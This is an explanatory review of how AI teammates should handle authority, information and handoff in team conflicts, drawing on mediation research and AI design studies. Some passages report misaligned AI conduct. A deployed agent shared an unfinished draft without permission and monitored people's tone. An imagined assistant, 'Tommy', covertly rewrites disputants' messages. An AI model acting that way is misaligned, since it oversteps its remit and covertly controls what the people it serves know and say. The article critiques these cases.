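# Authority and Handoff Rules for AI Teammates in Human Team Conflicts

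## What an AI teammate may be asked to do in a team conflict

An AI teammate is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that takes part in a team's shared communication or coordination, rather than only answering one person's private queries. It typically has its own account in the team's chat, where it reads messages, schedules meetings and sometimes posts unprompted. Colleagues also disagree and fall out there, so a company that deploys one needs rules for what it may do during a conflict, even if nobody bought it to handle conflict.

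*AI Teammates for Conflict Support* (Chen, Seitz and colleagues, 2026) describes a product team that cannot agree whether to use privacy-related data to increase sales. One side points to near-term revenue, the other to compliance and user trust. The example comes from design workshops in Germany and Japan, where participants imagined teamwork in 2035. An AI teammate summarises both views, names criteria for the decision, such as legal requirements and risk thresholds, and proposes a few options with safeguards. The people then decide. This is one of many possible divisions of labour, and it leaves open most of what a company's rules would have to specify: who calls the AI in, what it reads beforehand, and what happens if the two sides still disagree afterwards.

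### The AI as a third party

A human or AI who enters a conflict without being one of the disputants is a third party. Dispute resolution professionals distinguish third parties by how much power they hold. A facilitator guides a discussion without proposing or choosing its outcome. A mediator helps the disputants reach their own settlement and may suggest options. An arbitrator hears both sides and issues a decision, which the parties must accept in binding arbitration. These roles are standard in American government workplaces. The US Office of Personnel Management's *Alternate Dispute Resolution Handbook* recommends facilitation when emotions run low to moderate and the parties still trust each other enough to work together. It recommends mediation for highly polarised disputes in which talks have stalled or never started.

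People bring in a more involved third party as a dispute gets worse, but an AI might do better to step back at that point and fetch a person. The AI in the privacy dispute may also lack the standing to mediate. OPM describes a mediator as acceptable, impartial and neutral, but this AI belongs to the company whose sales are at stake, and the members who distrust the sales plan may never have agreed to its presence.

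Researchers do not agree that "teammate" is the right word. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, sorted 53 experimental papers on human-AI teams into five types of team and questioned whether findings carry over from one type to another. Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026), in *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, interviewed 17 employees of a large technology company who had worked alongside a shared agent. One rejected the label because teammates are human, while another belonged to a team that had given the agent a name and female pronouns. Rules about authority can be written without settling the question, but they have to cover a system in a shared space, where several people with different aims can see it and give it instructions. One interviewee described this situation by comparing the agent to an intern with nine people telling it what to do.

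### Task, process and relationship conflict

The privacy dispute could be about several things at once. Jehn (1997) studied everyday conflict in six work teams through repeated interviews and on-site observation in *A qualitative analysis of conflict types and dimensions in organizational groups*. Her three types are still the usual terms for describing team conflict.

- Task conflict is disagreement about the content of the work. Here: should the team use the data at all?
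- Process conflict is disagreement about how to organise the work. Here: must the compliance specialist sign off before the sales people build the campaign, or only before it goes live?
- Relationship conflict is disagreement between people as people. Here: a salesperson tells the channel that the compliance specialist blocks everything and enjoys it.

The types of conflict affect teams differently. Jehn found that relationship conflict harmed performance and satisfaction and that process conflict harmed performance, while the effect of task conflict depended on factors such as how emotional the dispute became. Redding, summarising a later analysis of 116 studies for a conflict-resolution centre at Columbia University, reports that conflict generally affects satisfaction and cohesion more than performance. An AI that tries to resolve every disagreement would therefore sometimes interrupt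 useful work.

A rule that lets the AI help with task conflict but keeps it out of relationship conflict is hard to apply, because researchers define the types differently. Chen and colleagues class the privacy dispute as task conflict, since the team is arguing over what to do. But De Dreu and Weingart (2003) list conflicts about values among their examples of relationship conflict, and how far a company should protect its users' privacy is at least partly a question of values. They also class disputes about procedures as task conflict, while other researchers would call them process conflict. Two reasonable designers could therefore build agents that behave differently in the same thread, even if each agent perfectly detected the types its designer had defined. A thread can also change type within a few messages, as the salesperson's remark shows.

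### Six levels of intervention

A level of intervention is how far the AI goes once it acts. Six are enough for most purposes.

| Level | What the AI does | In the privacy dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Watch | Reads and posts nothing | Follows the thread and keeps track of who has argued what |
| Notify | Reports a fact about the discussion | Points out that the launch is on Friday and the data question is still open |
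| Ask | Puts a question to the disputants | Asks which data the campaign needs and whether the legal department has seen the plan |
| Structure | Organises the discussion | Separates legality, user trust and revenue, and invites each side to speak on one before moving to the next |
| Recommend | Proposes an outcome or a set of options | Suggests using only data from customers who agreed to marketing, with a review after a month |
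| Decide | Chooses the outcome and puts it into effect | Approves the campaign and opens the data to the sales team |

A facilitator asks questions and structures the discussion. A mediator can also recommend a solution, and the AI in Chen and colleagues' scenario goes no further than that. An arbitrator or, more often at work, a manager makes the decision.

A step's place on the ladder is a poor guide to how much harm it can do. The effect of notifying depends largely on whom the AI notifies. Reminding the whole channel about Friday's deadline is mild, but telling a manager that two employees are fighting is escalation, which means taking the conflict to someone with more authority. That could hurt a disputant more than a recommendation everyone is free to ignore. Structuring the discussion also affects the outcome. If the AI puts legality first and the discussion stalls there, the revenue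 side may never get to make its case.

Giving an AI the power to decide a dispute can also undermine its lower-level roles, such as mediation. OPM describes a procedure in which one person first mediates and then, if talks fail, rules on the dispute. Critics worry that parties will disclose less, or argue more extreme positions, when they know that the mediator may later decide. The same worry would apply to an AI that talks sympathetically with both sides and later rules on their dispute. People need to know which role the AI is playing. *Exploring AI-Supported Disciplinary Mediation in Student Project Teams' Text-Based Communication* (2026), a design study with student teams, recommends that teams be able to tell when an AI is summarising, translating, advising or challenging, because each requires them to trust it in a different way.

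The ladder adapts the idea of levels of automation from engineering. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) examined how people and computers share control of remotely operated underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, and set out a scale of ten levels. At the bottom, the person does everything. Further up, the computer offers options, then suggests one, then carries it out if the person approves. At the top, it acts on its own and ignores the person. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divided a task into acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting, each of which can have its own level. An AI teammate that reads every channel and drafts a summary of the dispute, but leaves the choice to the team, is highly automated in acquiring and analysing information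 and hardly automated in deciding.

Critics have objected that such scales fix the division of labour in advance and treat people and machines as interchangeable. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), an American research review, reports this objection and the reply that levels can change during the work. Under adaptable automation, a person changes the level, as when the product team tells the AI to stop asking questions and suggest something. Under adaptive automation, the system changes it, so the AI moves from watching to structuring by itself when messages turn hostile. Studies comparing the two on workload, performance and preference have generally favoured letting the person choose, though the National Academies note that there are few such studies. They also concern people operating machines, who are not usually in conflict with each other.

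More recent scales for AI agents keep the basic idea. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define five levels by the user's role, from an operator who directs the work to an observer who watches it. They argue that developers can choose the level separately from the agent's ability, so they can require even a very capable agent to consult someone before every step. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's own agents by risk, adopts these levels and calls for stricter governance as autonomy rises.

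The notion of "the user" is hard to apply in a team conflict. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request. But if the revenue side asks the AI for a recommendation and the compliance side tells it to stay out, a rule that the AI must get the user's approval doesn't help until someone has decided whose approval counts.

### The four questions

A rule therefore needs more than a level of intervention. To be usable in the privacy dispute, it has to settle four questions.

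- The trigger: what event or signal permits the AI to act? It could be a request from a disputant, a fixed rule such as two days without a decision, or a detected rise in tension. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026), an online experiment, the instructions allowed a mediator to step in when the parties resorted to personal attacks.
- Information: what may the AI read, keep and repeat? The team's thread, its shared documents and one member's private messages to the AI are different cases.
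- Decision rights: which choices stay with people, and with which people? This includes the override, a person's power to stop, reverse or ignore what the AI does.
- The handoff: when does the AI transfer the conflict to named people, who are they, and what do they need to know to continue?

Most attention goes to decision rights. The rule "a human makes the final decision" is easy to write, but it doesn't settle what else an AI teammate may do in a conflict. Qadri and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that this matters. More than 20 teams used their system, Team Agent, over five months. It could file bugs, summarise threads, coach people on how they communicated and encourage them to take a derailing conversation out of the group chat. Team Agent caused trouble even though its listed functions did not include ruling on disagreements.

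Some of the trouble came from bad timing. One interviewee said the agent interrupted lively debates to suggest that the two sides meet. Another said this was worse than an interruption because, once the agent had proposed a meeting, someone had to turn down a colleague even though neither of them wanted to meet. The agent did better when the signal was simple. For example, an interviewee thought it did well when it asked two people dominating a 1,500-person channel to move to a side thread. Qadri and colleagues conclude that the agent could use features such as message volume but could not reliably tell brainstorming from conflict.

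Deciding what information to share caused separate problems. When colleagues asked one employee how a poster was coming along, the agent posted a link to the unfinished draft, which it had found in the team's folder. Nobody had told it the draft was not ready for others to see. A slip like this could be serious in the privacy dispute. If the compliance specialist privately told the AI that she was no longer sure the law forbids the plan, and the AI included this in a neutral summary, it would weaken her position without recommending anything. Team Agent's developers guarded against this kind of leak by keeping one-to-one conversations out of the group chat's context. Some users then found the agent less useful because it could not act on background they had wanted it to have.

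Even letting an agent monitor a team's conversations has drawbacks. Several interviewees were shocked when the agent privately messaged people about their tone, and one said they now felt a need to be positive all the time. Some moved discussions, including ones about hiring decisions, to chats without the agent. The agent can't help with a conflict that moves to a private channel, and some of the colleagues involved may not be in that channel either.

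An AI's response to a problem can prevent a handoff. An interviewee reported that when the agent reacted to a call for help, colleagues stayed silent because they assumed someone was dealing with it, although nobody was. In the privacy dispute, an AI that posts "I have noted both positions" could lead each side to believe that the manager is now handling the matter.

These accounts come from 17 people at one company, 11 of them software engineers, and the researchers deliberately recruited both enthusiasts and sceptics. The accounts show that such failures happen but give little indication of how often. They are most useful on triggers and information. The only evidence on handoff is the one report of silence. The evidence on decision rights is mainly opinion, and the opinions differ. One interviewee held that employees are paid to make the decisions, while another wanted an agent willing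 to challenge people.

Direct evidence from real workplace conflicts is even scarcer. Chen and colleagues explain that they used imagined scenarios because AI agents for conflict support were not yet widely available, although companies now sell shared agents for team chat. Other researchers have also worked indirectly, by studying human mediators and managers, running design workshops, putting AI systems into live group discussions, and testing them on recorded or simulated disputes. Product permissions and employment law show what an agent can and may do, and other fields have studied how one person hands work to another. The studies vary in how closely they resemble a workplace conflict. The disputants in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* played buyers and sellers. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) tested an AI that prepares people for mediation,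 using a conflict between roommates in two studies of 38 and 22 participants. The paper cautions that its results may not carry over to disputes at work.

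## Control of process and outcome: what research on human mediators and managers found

Psychologists and management researchers have studied human third parties since the 1970s, often by asking people which ways of settling a dispute they find fair. Their findings mainly concern decision rights. Mediators' professional codes add rules about information and when to stop. Neither the research nor the codes help much with triggers for stepping in, since the third party in most experiments has already entered the dispute, and neither explains how to hand a conflict to someone else.

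### Process control and decision control

*Procedural Justice* (1975), by the social psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker, drew the central distinction between process control and decision control. Process control is power over how the parties to a dispute present their evidence, and decision control is power over the outcome. The compliance specialist in the privacy dispute has process control if she can raise the risks she thinks matter, at the length she thinks they need. She has decision control if the campaign can't go ahead without her agreement. An AI that sorts the discussion into legality, trust and revenue takes some process control from both sides but leaves decision control unchanged.

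In one experiment, Thibaut and Walker put people on trial for business espionage in a hypothetical case. They led some to believe they were guilty and others to believe they were innocent, and told the rest nothing. Some trials were adversary, with lawyers presenting each side's case, and others were inquisitorial, with the court gathering the evidence. Diamond and Zeisel, who reviewed Thibaut and Walker's book in 1977, report that both the accused and observers favoured the adversary trial. Students in the United States, England, France and Germany also chose adversary presentation when Thibaut and Walker offered them several procedures.

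The judge decided the verdict in both kinds of trial, so people preferred having a say even without the power to decide. Bobocel and Gosse, in *Procedural Justice*, a 2015 history of this research, report that later studies repeatedly confirmed the result. People who can give their input, which researchers came to call "voice", find a decision fairer and accept it more readily, even when it goes against them. Much of the later work was done in organisations, on matters such as appraisals, pay and layoffs.

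People differ more in how much control they want over the decision than in whether they want a chance to present evidence. In *Procedure*, LaTour, Houlden and colleagues (1976) gave 256 students, half in North Carolina and half in Hamburg, an assault case in which ten pieces of evidence favoured the accuser and four the accused. Most students took the part of a disputant, and law students played the third party. They considered twelve procedures, ranging from a judge who runs everything to bargaining with no third party. The Americans liked the adversary trial most and bargaining least. The Germans liked mediation with a representative for each side most and a court investigation led by an active judge least. Both groups preferred procedures that gave fuller opportunity to present evidence. A company with teams in several countries therefore has better grounds for letting everyone speak than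 for any single rule on who decides, although the study tested only students, half a century ago.

LaTour and colleagues had also expected control over the process to emerge as a separate criterion, but the opportunity to present evidence emerged instead. They suspected that students had taken "control over the process" to mean the formalities. Similarly, Thibaut and Walker found that people thought a procedure was equally just whether the judge was active or passive. If that holds in a team channel, an AI could set an agenda and ask questions without seeming unfair, provided each side still gets to make its whole case.

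Diamond and Zeisel objected that the original experiments used college students, who may be less willing than other adults to let a third party decide. They also objected that the inquisitorial trials were sometimes a parody of European courts, where lawyers also suggest evidence and ask questions. These criticisms seriously weaken Thibaut and Walker's claim that one legal system is better than the other, but they matter less for the finding about voice, which does not depend on comparing legal systems and which other researchers have reproduced with employees.

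In another experiment, Thibaut and Walker biased some decision-makers by reading them earlier cases that mostly ended in a finding of unlawful conduct. The decision-makers then received fifty short statements about a case, half for each side. The bias affected the verdict more when one presenter delivered all fifty statements than when two opponents each delivered their own half. Whichever side came last also had more influence. Diamond and Zeisel suggest that people discount what a partisan tells them but are less wary when a presenter seems balanced. A manager who reads an AI's neutral summary of the privacy dispute is also relying on a single presenter. It would be safer to give the manager each side's case in its own words, with the AI's summary as a supplement.

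### Why a say matters when it changes nothing

Thibaut and Walker thought people want to present their case because it gives them indirect control over the result. The social psychologists Allan Lind and Tom Tyler argued in 1988 that this was only part of the explanation. In their group-value model, people also learn where they stand in a group they care about from how an authority treats them. Someone who loses an argument but gets a serious hearing still learns that the group respects them. Bobocel and Gosse list the three things people look for in this model: neutrality, trust in the authority's intentions, and recognition of their standing through polite treatment and respect for their rights.

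In two studies of conflicts, including conflicts between two people, in more than one culture, Lind, Tyler and Huo (1997) found that voice appeared to affect perceived fairness through people's judgments of how they were treated. But the evidence is mixed. *Testing a Model of Voice, Control, Procedural Justice, and Organizational Commitment* reports a survey of 157 production workers about budgeting. Voice made the procedure seem fairer by giving workers a sense of control, but the study did not confirm a separate benefit from expressing themselves. Other researchers doubt that procedure matters so much. An article in the bibliography *Recent Publications on Procedural Fairness (2016)* reports many experiments on government decisions in which a favourable outcome increased acceptance far more than a fair procedure did.

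The two explanations of why people value voice lead to different rules for an AI teammate. If people want influence, it may be enough for the decision-maker to read what they told the AI. If they want recognition, they may need to be heard by someone whose respect matters in the team, and the AI's attention may mean little to them, however carefully it paraphrases their views.

### Managers as third parties

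At work the third party is often a manager, who has power over the disputants before and after the dispute. Blair Sheppard, a management researcher, classified managers in 1984 by the control they take. *Disputant Reactions to Managerial Conflict Resolution Tactics* (Cropanzano, Aguinis and colleagues, 1999) draws on his work and later studies to describe five common tactics, any of which an AI teammate could imitate.

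| Tactic | Who runs the discussion | Who chooses the outcome | An AI doing the same in the privacy dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inquisitorial | The manager | The manager | Questions both sides, then approves or blocks the campaign |
| Adversarial | The disputants | The manager | Lets both sides post their full case, then approves or blocks the campaign |
| Mediation, or advising | The disputants, with the manager's help | The disputants | Helps the team compare options and leaves the choice to them |
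| Providing impetus | The disputants | The disputants, under pressure | Announces that the director will decide on Friday unless they settle it first |
| Avoidance | The disputants | The disputants | Reads the thread and posts nothing |

Managers seem to prefer taking charge. Cropanzano and colleagues report that the inquisitorial style was the most common in Sheppard's interviews, and that supervisors in another survey most often resolved conflicts by using their authority. The 74 managers surveyed by Shapiro and Rosen ignored the problem 18.9% of the time and used incentives or threats about 16% of the time. Their approach also depends on the workplace. In *Third party intervention strategies of managers in subordinates' conflicts in Turkey*, Kozan, Ergin and Varoglu found that supervisors in Ankara mediated more where the organisation valued harmony, but where it also delegated little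 authority, they were more inquisitorial. Supervisors used pressure when a conflict had a high impact and could get out of control.

Disputants tend to prefer mediation. In *Managers Handling Disputes* (1988; journal article 1989), Karambayya and Brett had 69 MBA students work through three simulated disputes. Compromises were most likely when the third party mediated, and both mediation and compromise made the procedure seem fairer. In *Effects of Formal Authority and Experience on 3rd-Party Roles, Outcomes* (1992), Karambayya, Brett and Lytle compared third parties with and without formal authority, and included executives as well as MBA students. According to Cropanzano and colleagues, both students and managers preferred the more advisory approach, and third parties tended to be more autocratic than disputants wanted.

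Cropanzano and colleagues asked 330 students in Argentina, the Dominican Republic, Mexico and the United States to imagine a serious disagreement with a colleague about a project, and to rate all five tactics. They concluded that managers do best as impartial facilitators or as inquisitorial judges. This seems to contradict the earlier work, but the contradiction mostly disappears if students read the descriptions as printed, because two of the labels are swapped compared with the paper's own definitions. Under the inquisitorial label, the manager sits quietly while both sides present their case. Under the adversarial label, the manager interrupts and asks questions. On a scale where 50 is average, American students gave mediation 73 for fairness, a manager who listens and then decides 64, and a manager who controls the presentation and then decides 54. They gave an order to sort it out 31,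 and doing nothing 25. Only the 38 Dominican students rated listening and then deciding as fairer than mediation.

The low score for doing nothing does not mean that an AI should always step in. Cropanzano and colleagues suggest that people see avoidance as a manager neglecting a duty. An AI teammate has that duty only if the company assigns it.

*Intravention* (Conlon, Carnevale and Murnighan, 1991) tested whether third parties act differently when they can impose a settlement. In the experiment, 222 business students helped two managers, in fact computer programs, who disagreed on three issues about client accounts and promotion rules. Splitting the difference on every issue gave the managers 240 points between them, but they could get 320 if each gave way on the issue it cared about least. Some students played a colleague who could only make suggestions, and others played a boss who could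 impose a settlement. The bosses imposed one in 66% of cases, and only 44% of those settlements reflected the managers' underlying interests. The bosses also used more pressure than the colleagues and thought themselves more influential. Because they had both higher rank and the power to impose, the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

Conlon and colleagues also gave some students a personal stake in the result. Those students' proposals were worth slightly less to the two managers, averaging 246 points compared with 259 for students without a stake. A company that rewards its AI agent for closing threads quickly gives it something like a personal stake, and a quick compromise may serve that goal better than the trade the disputants would have found with more time.

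### The case for a third party that decides

Disputants sometimes want someone else to decide. In Thibaut and Walker's first study, people preferred more third-party control when time was short, when a standard solution existed and when the two sides were competing. In a second study, mediation produced fewer settlements when the parties' interests were clearly opposed. But the experiments prohibited compromise, and Diamond and Zeisel point out that most legal disputes end in compromise. The experiments are therefore weak evidence about an ordinary disagreement over a campaign, where the team could compromise by using less data or running a trial.

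*How Litigants Evaluate the Characteristics of Legal Procedures* surveyed 413 people with new civil cases in California, Oregon and Utah. They preferred procedures in which a third party has control, particularly with an attorney speaking for them, and least liked speaking freely with the other side. Unlike most colleagues in a dispute, these people had already gone to court, but a rule that always sends disputing colleagues back to talk to each other will still suit some of them badly.

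A third party's power to decide a dispute may improve the talks beforehand. Conlon and colleagues describe research at a community mediation centre where some mediators would rule on the dispute if talks failed. Disputants were less hostile and did more joint problem solving with these mediators than with mediators who had no such power. They may still have disclosed less, as critics of combining the two roles fear, because people can behave better while hiding their weak points.

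Conflicts between people of unequal power are harder. A junior employee may agree to a "voluntary" settlement with a senior colleague because refusing is risky, so letting the disputants decide can mean letting the senior one decide. Even so, the weaker side may not welcome a judge. LaTour and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people with weak evidence wanted less third-party control and people with strong evidence wanted more. People who didn't yet know how strong their evidence would be chose procedures they believed favoured the weaker side but gave both sides access. The experiment varied the strength of evidence rather than rank, and a junior employee can have strong evidence.

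Some disagreements also have a right answer. *A [Relational] Theory of Procedure* summarises Thibaut and Walker's 1978 distinction between cognitive conflicts, which are about what is true, and conflicts of interest, which are about who should get what. The privacy dispute contains both. Whether the law permits this use of the data is a question for the legal department, and more discussion between sales and compliance won't settle it. How much user trust the company should risk for revenue is partly a conflict of interest.

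These are good arguments for giving someone the power to decide, but not specifically for giving it to the AI. A team can name the product director in advance to decide, and have the AI point out on Wednesday that the question is still open. That deals with the deadline and the deadlock without giving decision control to the AI, whose fairness as a judge none of this research tested.

### What mediators' codes require

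Professional mediators work under rules that researchers' fairness ratings do not measure. The main American code is the *Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators* (2005), issued by the American Arbitration Association, the American Bar Association and the Association for Conflict Resolution. It has the force of law only if a court or regulator adopts it, and Exon warns in *Mediation Standards of Conduct* that such codes may lack "any teeth". It is still the most developed account of what a third party without decision control owes the disputants, and an AI teammate would have trouble meeting several of its requirements.

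The first is self-determination, which means that parties must make free and informed choices about the process as well as the outcome, including who mediates, whether to take part and when to leave. When the company has already installed an AI in the channel, the parties haven't chosen their mediator. Asking both sides for consent before the AI does more than watch would help, but only if they can refuse without consequences.

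Impartiality includes avoiding the appearance of bias. A mediator must disclose any relationship that could reasonably raise doubts about their impartiality, and may then continue if all parties agree. If a conflict of interest might reasonably seem to undermine the mediation's integrity, the mediator must withdraw even if everyone wants them to stay. An employer's AI could disclose who configured it and what it is meant to achieve. That might be enough when two colleagues disagree about a deadline, but relying on disclosure would be hard to defend when an employee is in a dispute with the company, which controls the AI.

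Under the Model Standards, a mediator may not pass on anything from a private session, directly or indirectly, without the consent of the person who disclosed it. An AI following this rule could not reveal the compliance specialist's private doubts about the law, even by hinting at them with a question in the channel. Mediators also should not tell outsiders how the parties behaved, though they may report, if required, who attended and whether the parties reached a resolution. This makes a handoff difficult, because a manager who takes over needs to know more than that the conflict was not resolved. The AI would therefore have to agree with both sides on what it may pass on, preferably before they confide in it. Employment law sets separate limits on employers' use of employee data.

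Under the Model Standards, mediators must withdraw when they can no longer be impartial. If they can't mediate competently, they must take appropriate steps, such as withdrawing or asking for help. A human mediator withdraws by leaving the room, but an AI teammate could stop mediating and still read the channel. A useful rule would specify whether withdrawal also ends the AI's access to the thread and what happens to its notes. The Model Standards also bar mediators from taking on another role in the same dispute without the parties' consent, so an AI that began by helping the team talk would need that consent before advising their manager on whom to back.

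Mediation bodies have recently added guidance on AI, written mostly for human mediators who use it as a tool. The UK Family Mediation Council's *Guidance on the use of AI in Family Mediation* (2026) requires human judgement throughout and client consent to the use of tools. It also tells mediators to check what outside data a tool can reach, who can see it, and whether it could make them appear partial. The Virginia Courts' *Best Practices for the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Technology* recommend letting parties opt out of mediation if any use of technology makes them uncomfortable. The Singapore Mediation Centre's *Prompt Engineering Guide for Mediators* (2026) gives mediators a sample statement telling parties that AI output may contain errors and biases and that the mediator assesses it independently.

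All of this assumes a professional who checks the output and answers for it. If an AI teammate mediates by itself, nobody does this unless the company assigns someone. An AI may also join a session before the parties have consented. The UK's Civil Mediation Council surveyed mediators on AI in 2026 and publicised one mediator's account of an AI appearing uninvited in a session.

### Which findings carry over to an AI

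Findings about how people handle information have the best chance of carrying over to AI teammates, because a human still reads the single summary, gives the last speaker more weight and follows the way someone frames the problem. Elangovan (2005), in *Framing effects in managerial third-party intervention*, found that framing influences managers who act as third parties, contrary to the usual view that an outsider is more objective. An AI could strengthen this effect by framing disputes the same way for every manager, or reduce it by showing the dispute as each side describes it.

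Software might meet some standards of fairness more easily than a human manager. Bobocel and Gosse describe six that the psychologist Gerald Leventhal proposed in 1980, including consistency between people and over time, accurate information, and a way to reverse mistakes. A company can build an override into its agent. It can also check whether the agent gives both sides the same chance to respond, which it would struggle to do as closely with a busy manager.

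The effects of respect are much less certain to transfer to an AI. Lind and Tyler argue that a hearing matters because it comes from an authority that represents the group. An AI can thank the compliance specialist for her concerns, but it has no standing of its own in the group, so it can't confirm hers. The company may also seem disrespectful if it assigns software to hear a complaint that she thinks deserves a person. *When Will Grievants Desire Voice? (2000)* reports two laboratory studies in which people's motivation to speak up varied with the characteristics of the authority hearing the grievance. That is a reason to test whether voice has the same effects when the listener is an AI.

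Findings about managers who mediate also depend on accountability. A manager can later reward or punish the disputants, and the disputants can complain about the manager. An AI has neither relationship with them, and participants in Chen and colleagues' design workshops thought an AI cannot carry responsibility. Some of mediation's success in these studies may come from the manager's authority. An AI that uses this authority by reporting to the manager would be providing impetus, however its messages are worded.

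Practising mediators object on similar grounds. Wake, in *Creative Tension*, argues that AI can debate and disagree but that only people have "skin in the game", because their ideas are tied to emotions and experience. Floyd, head of investigations at the firm CMP, worries that it's unclear who is to blame for an AI's mistakes and that polished messages make colleagues doubt each other's sincerity. He wants companies to train people for difficult conversations face to face. However, *The Role of AI in Mediation* (South, 2025) describes mediators as divided, since some already use AI tools while others worry about losing the human core of their work.

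Wake, whose organisation sells workplace mediation, cites a UK study in which nearly three-quarters of mediation participants said it had fully or largely resolved their conflict. That is encouraging, but people who agree to mediation may be more willing to settle than those who refuse it.

The best reply is that many teams have no mediator to begin with. Conlon and colleagues cite researchers who think that managers rarely mediate and usually impose a solution instead, and the managers Shapiro and Rosen studied often did nothing. The International Bar Association's *Guidelines on the use of generative AI in mediation* (2025) state that AI could cut costs and widen access if mediators use it with safeguards. Without an AI's questions, teammates in a small disagreement about a launch date may just keep sending irritated messages for three more days.

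This reply works better for early disputes than for serious ones. Wake advises stepping in before a conflict becomes entrenched, and an AI teammate is well placed to do that. He also recommends an outside mediator when emotions run high or when the in-house mediator seems to have a stake in the conflict. The company's own AI isn't an outsider, so a team without a mediator will still need access to an outside one in those cases.

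## What workers and students would allow: design workshops and a prototype

People may reject an intervention from software that they would accept from a human mediator. Researchers have begun to ask people about this in workshops, interviews and surveys, and one research team questioned students after they had argued alongside a working prototype. The answers are most useful on decision rights and information, because people describe in some detail which decisions an AI should leave to them and what information it should keep private. On triggers, they mainly agree that badly timed interventions do harm. They say very little about handoff, except that people should control it.

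### Ten imagined AI teammates

*(AI)ming For Harmony* (Chen, Seitz and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account of the workshops behind the privacy dispute. The researchers held five workshops, with 12 people in Germany and 16 in Japan. Over about three hours, groups used the researchers' worksheets and story templates to imagine a working day in 2035, build a team around a character called Ann, invent a conflict for the team and design an AI teammate to deal with it. They then discussed their hopes and fears.

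The groups came up with ten AI teammates, several named after characters such as R2D2, Doraemon and Hello Kitty. One, called Moses, handles what is recognisably the privacy dispute, working in the background and drawing on legal databases and company documents. Two others show how differently the groups imagined the job.

A German group invented Tommy, an AI teammate that works almost imperceptibly in a team's chat. In the story, Phillip is overloaded and uses AI to help him write code. Hannah wants people to write all the code but still expects him to be highly productive. As their exchange gets angrier, Tommy starts rewriting each message before it reaches the other person, using stored information about what the recipient is sensitive to. Each reads a gentler version of what the other wrote, and the tension eases.

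Tommy is hard to place on the ladder of intervention because it never recommends or decides anything, yet it controls what each disputant knows about the other. It also does not address the cause of the conflict. Phillip still has too much work, and Hannah may be slower to notice because she no longer sees how frustrated he is. In the privacy dispute, the compliance specialist might write that the plan is illegal and that she will report it. If Tommy softens this to say that she has some concerns about the legal side, the sales team misses a warning it needed.

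The group's fears about Tommy included data risks, unfairness, damage to work relationships and people losing control of their conversations. A safer design would suggest the gentler wording to the writer before the message is sent. The writer could refuse it, and the reader would know that the words were a colleague's.

A Japanese group invented Anpanman, a visible AI mediator with a body. In their story, Hannah and Ben disagree about how to process data because of ethical and data protection concerns. Their team has no shared basis for judging what is acceptable. Ben talks to Anpanman and gives it files. It picks out the relevant points, sets out the legal and company rules, and helps structure the discussion, and the team reaches a clearer decision. Because Ben is one of the disputants, the AI starts from one side's documents, but nobody in the story objects. A rule on information would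 need to let Hannah see those files and add her own.

In the story, Chen and colleagues describe Anpanman's conflict as one about data ethics, but in their comparison of all ten concepts they describe it as one about an unfair division of work between remote and on-site staff. An AI that explains data protection rules could help with the first dispute but would be of little use to someone who feels overworked. Anpanman is therefore poor evidence about which conflicts people would let a visible mediator handle.

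### What both countries asked for, and where they differed

Participants in both countries expected people to authorise the AI's interventions explicitly and to be able to reverse and override them easily. They wanted to know who had called the AI in and whose preferences it reflected. They also wanted ways to challenge its contributions when these shaped the outcome, and clear limits on the data it could access.

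These demands make sensible defaults for a company's rules, but although a team can undo an AI's change to a document, it can't make people forget a private doubt the AI has posted. Requiring permission beforehand protects people much better than an undo button when an action would disclose information. The demand for authorisation also doesn't settle whose approval counts when the people in the conflict disagree about involving the AI.

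Chen and colleagues also compared the two countries.

- Roles: three of the four German concepts cast the AI as a mediator or supporter, and three structured the conversation. Four of the six Japanese concepts cast it as a tool or analyst, and five offered decision support or guidance.
- Causes of conflict: clashes of values and beliefs accounted for 11 of 25 coded triggers in Japan and 9 of 31 in Germany. The Japanese ones were often about data use and priorities.
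- Hopes: 21 of the 29 German notes were about benefits to people and teams. In Japan, 14 of 27 were about better processes, capability and performance.
- Fears: 15 of the 31 German notes were about harm to people and culture. In Japan, 8 of 25 were about losing control during the interaction, and 3 were about data integrity and security, compared with 1 in Germany.

The differences may have little to do with nationality. The German participants were mostly students recruited through university mailing lists, with an average age of 25. The Japanese participants were mid-career professionals from a commercial panel, in jobs such as engineering, sales and administration, with an average age of almost 40. In either country, someone who has run projects for fifteen years may care more about fast decisions than a student does. Chen and colleagues therefore warn against reading the contrasts as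 cultural effects. Two coders also agreed only moderately on how to classify the hopes and fears. Their agreement was 0.61 and 0.56, compared with 0.93 for the imagined conflicts, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

The reported contrast between German and Japanese preferences for a visible AI looks especially weak. Chen and colleagues write that German participants more often wanted an unobtrusive AI, while Japanese participants imagined an embodied one appearing briefly. But their own comparison classes half of each country's concepts as visible (two of four from Germany and three of six from Japan). This gives a company no good reason to make its agent less visible in Germany than in Japan.

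### Who decides: the part most groups left out

The groups rarely specified who had the authority to decide. When they didn't, Chen and colleagues recorded it as unspecified rather than guessing. Even when a group called its AI a leader, the AI mostly structured discussions, found evidence or reworded messages. Hello Kitty had the strongest role, using emotional cues to guide the team's decisions. The law in some places restricts employers from collecting such cues.

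Participants said that the people in a conflict should remain responsible for resolving it. That rules out an AI that imposes an outcome, but it leaves open what happens when those people can't agree, such as when two members want the campaign and two oppose it.

Chen and colleagues' *AI Teammates for Conflict Support* offers a way to spot this gap. It combines the workshop material with 23 earlier studies in a seven-step taxonomy, a fixed set of labels for describing what an AI does in a conflict, and applies the taxonomy to the privacy dispute. The "trigger cues" in step 2 are sources of tension between people, not the trigger that permits the AI to act.

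| Step | What the analyst records | The privacy dispute |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Conflict type | The main thing people are contesting: the task, the process or the relationship | Task conflict |
| 2. Trigger cues | Any source of tension that the material clearly supports | Disagreements about priorities, about values and beliefs, and about AI and data use |
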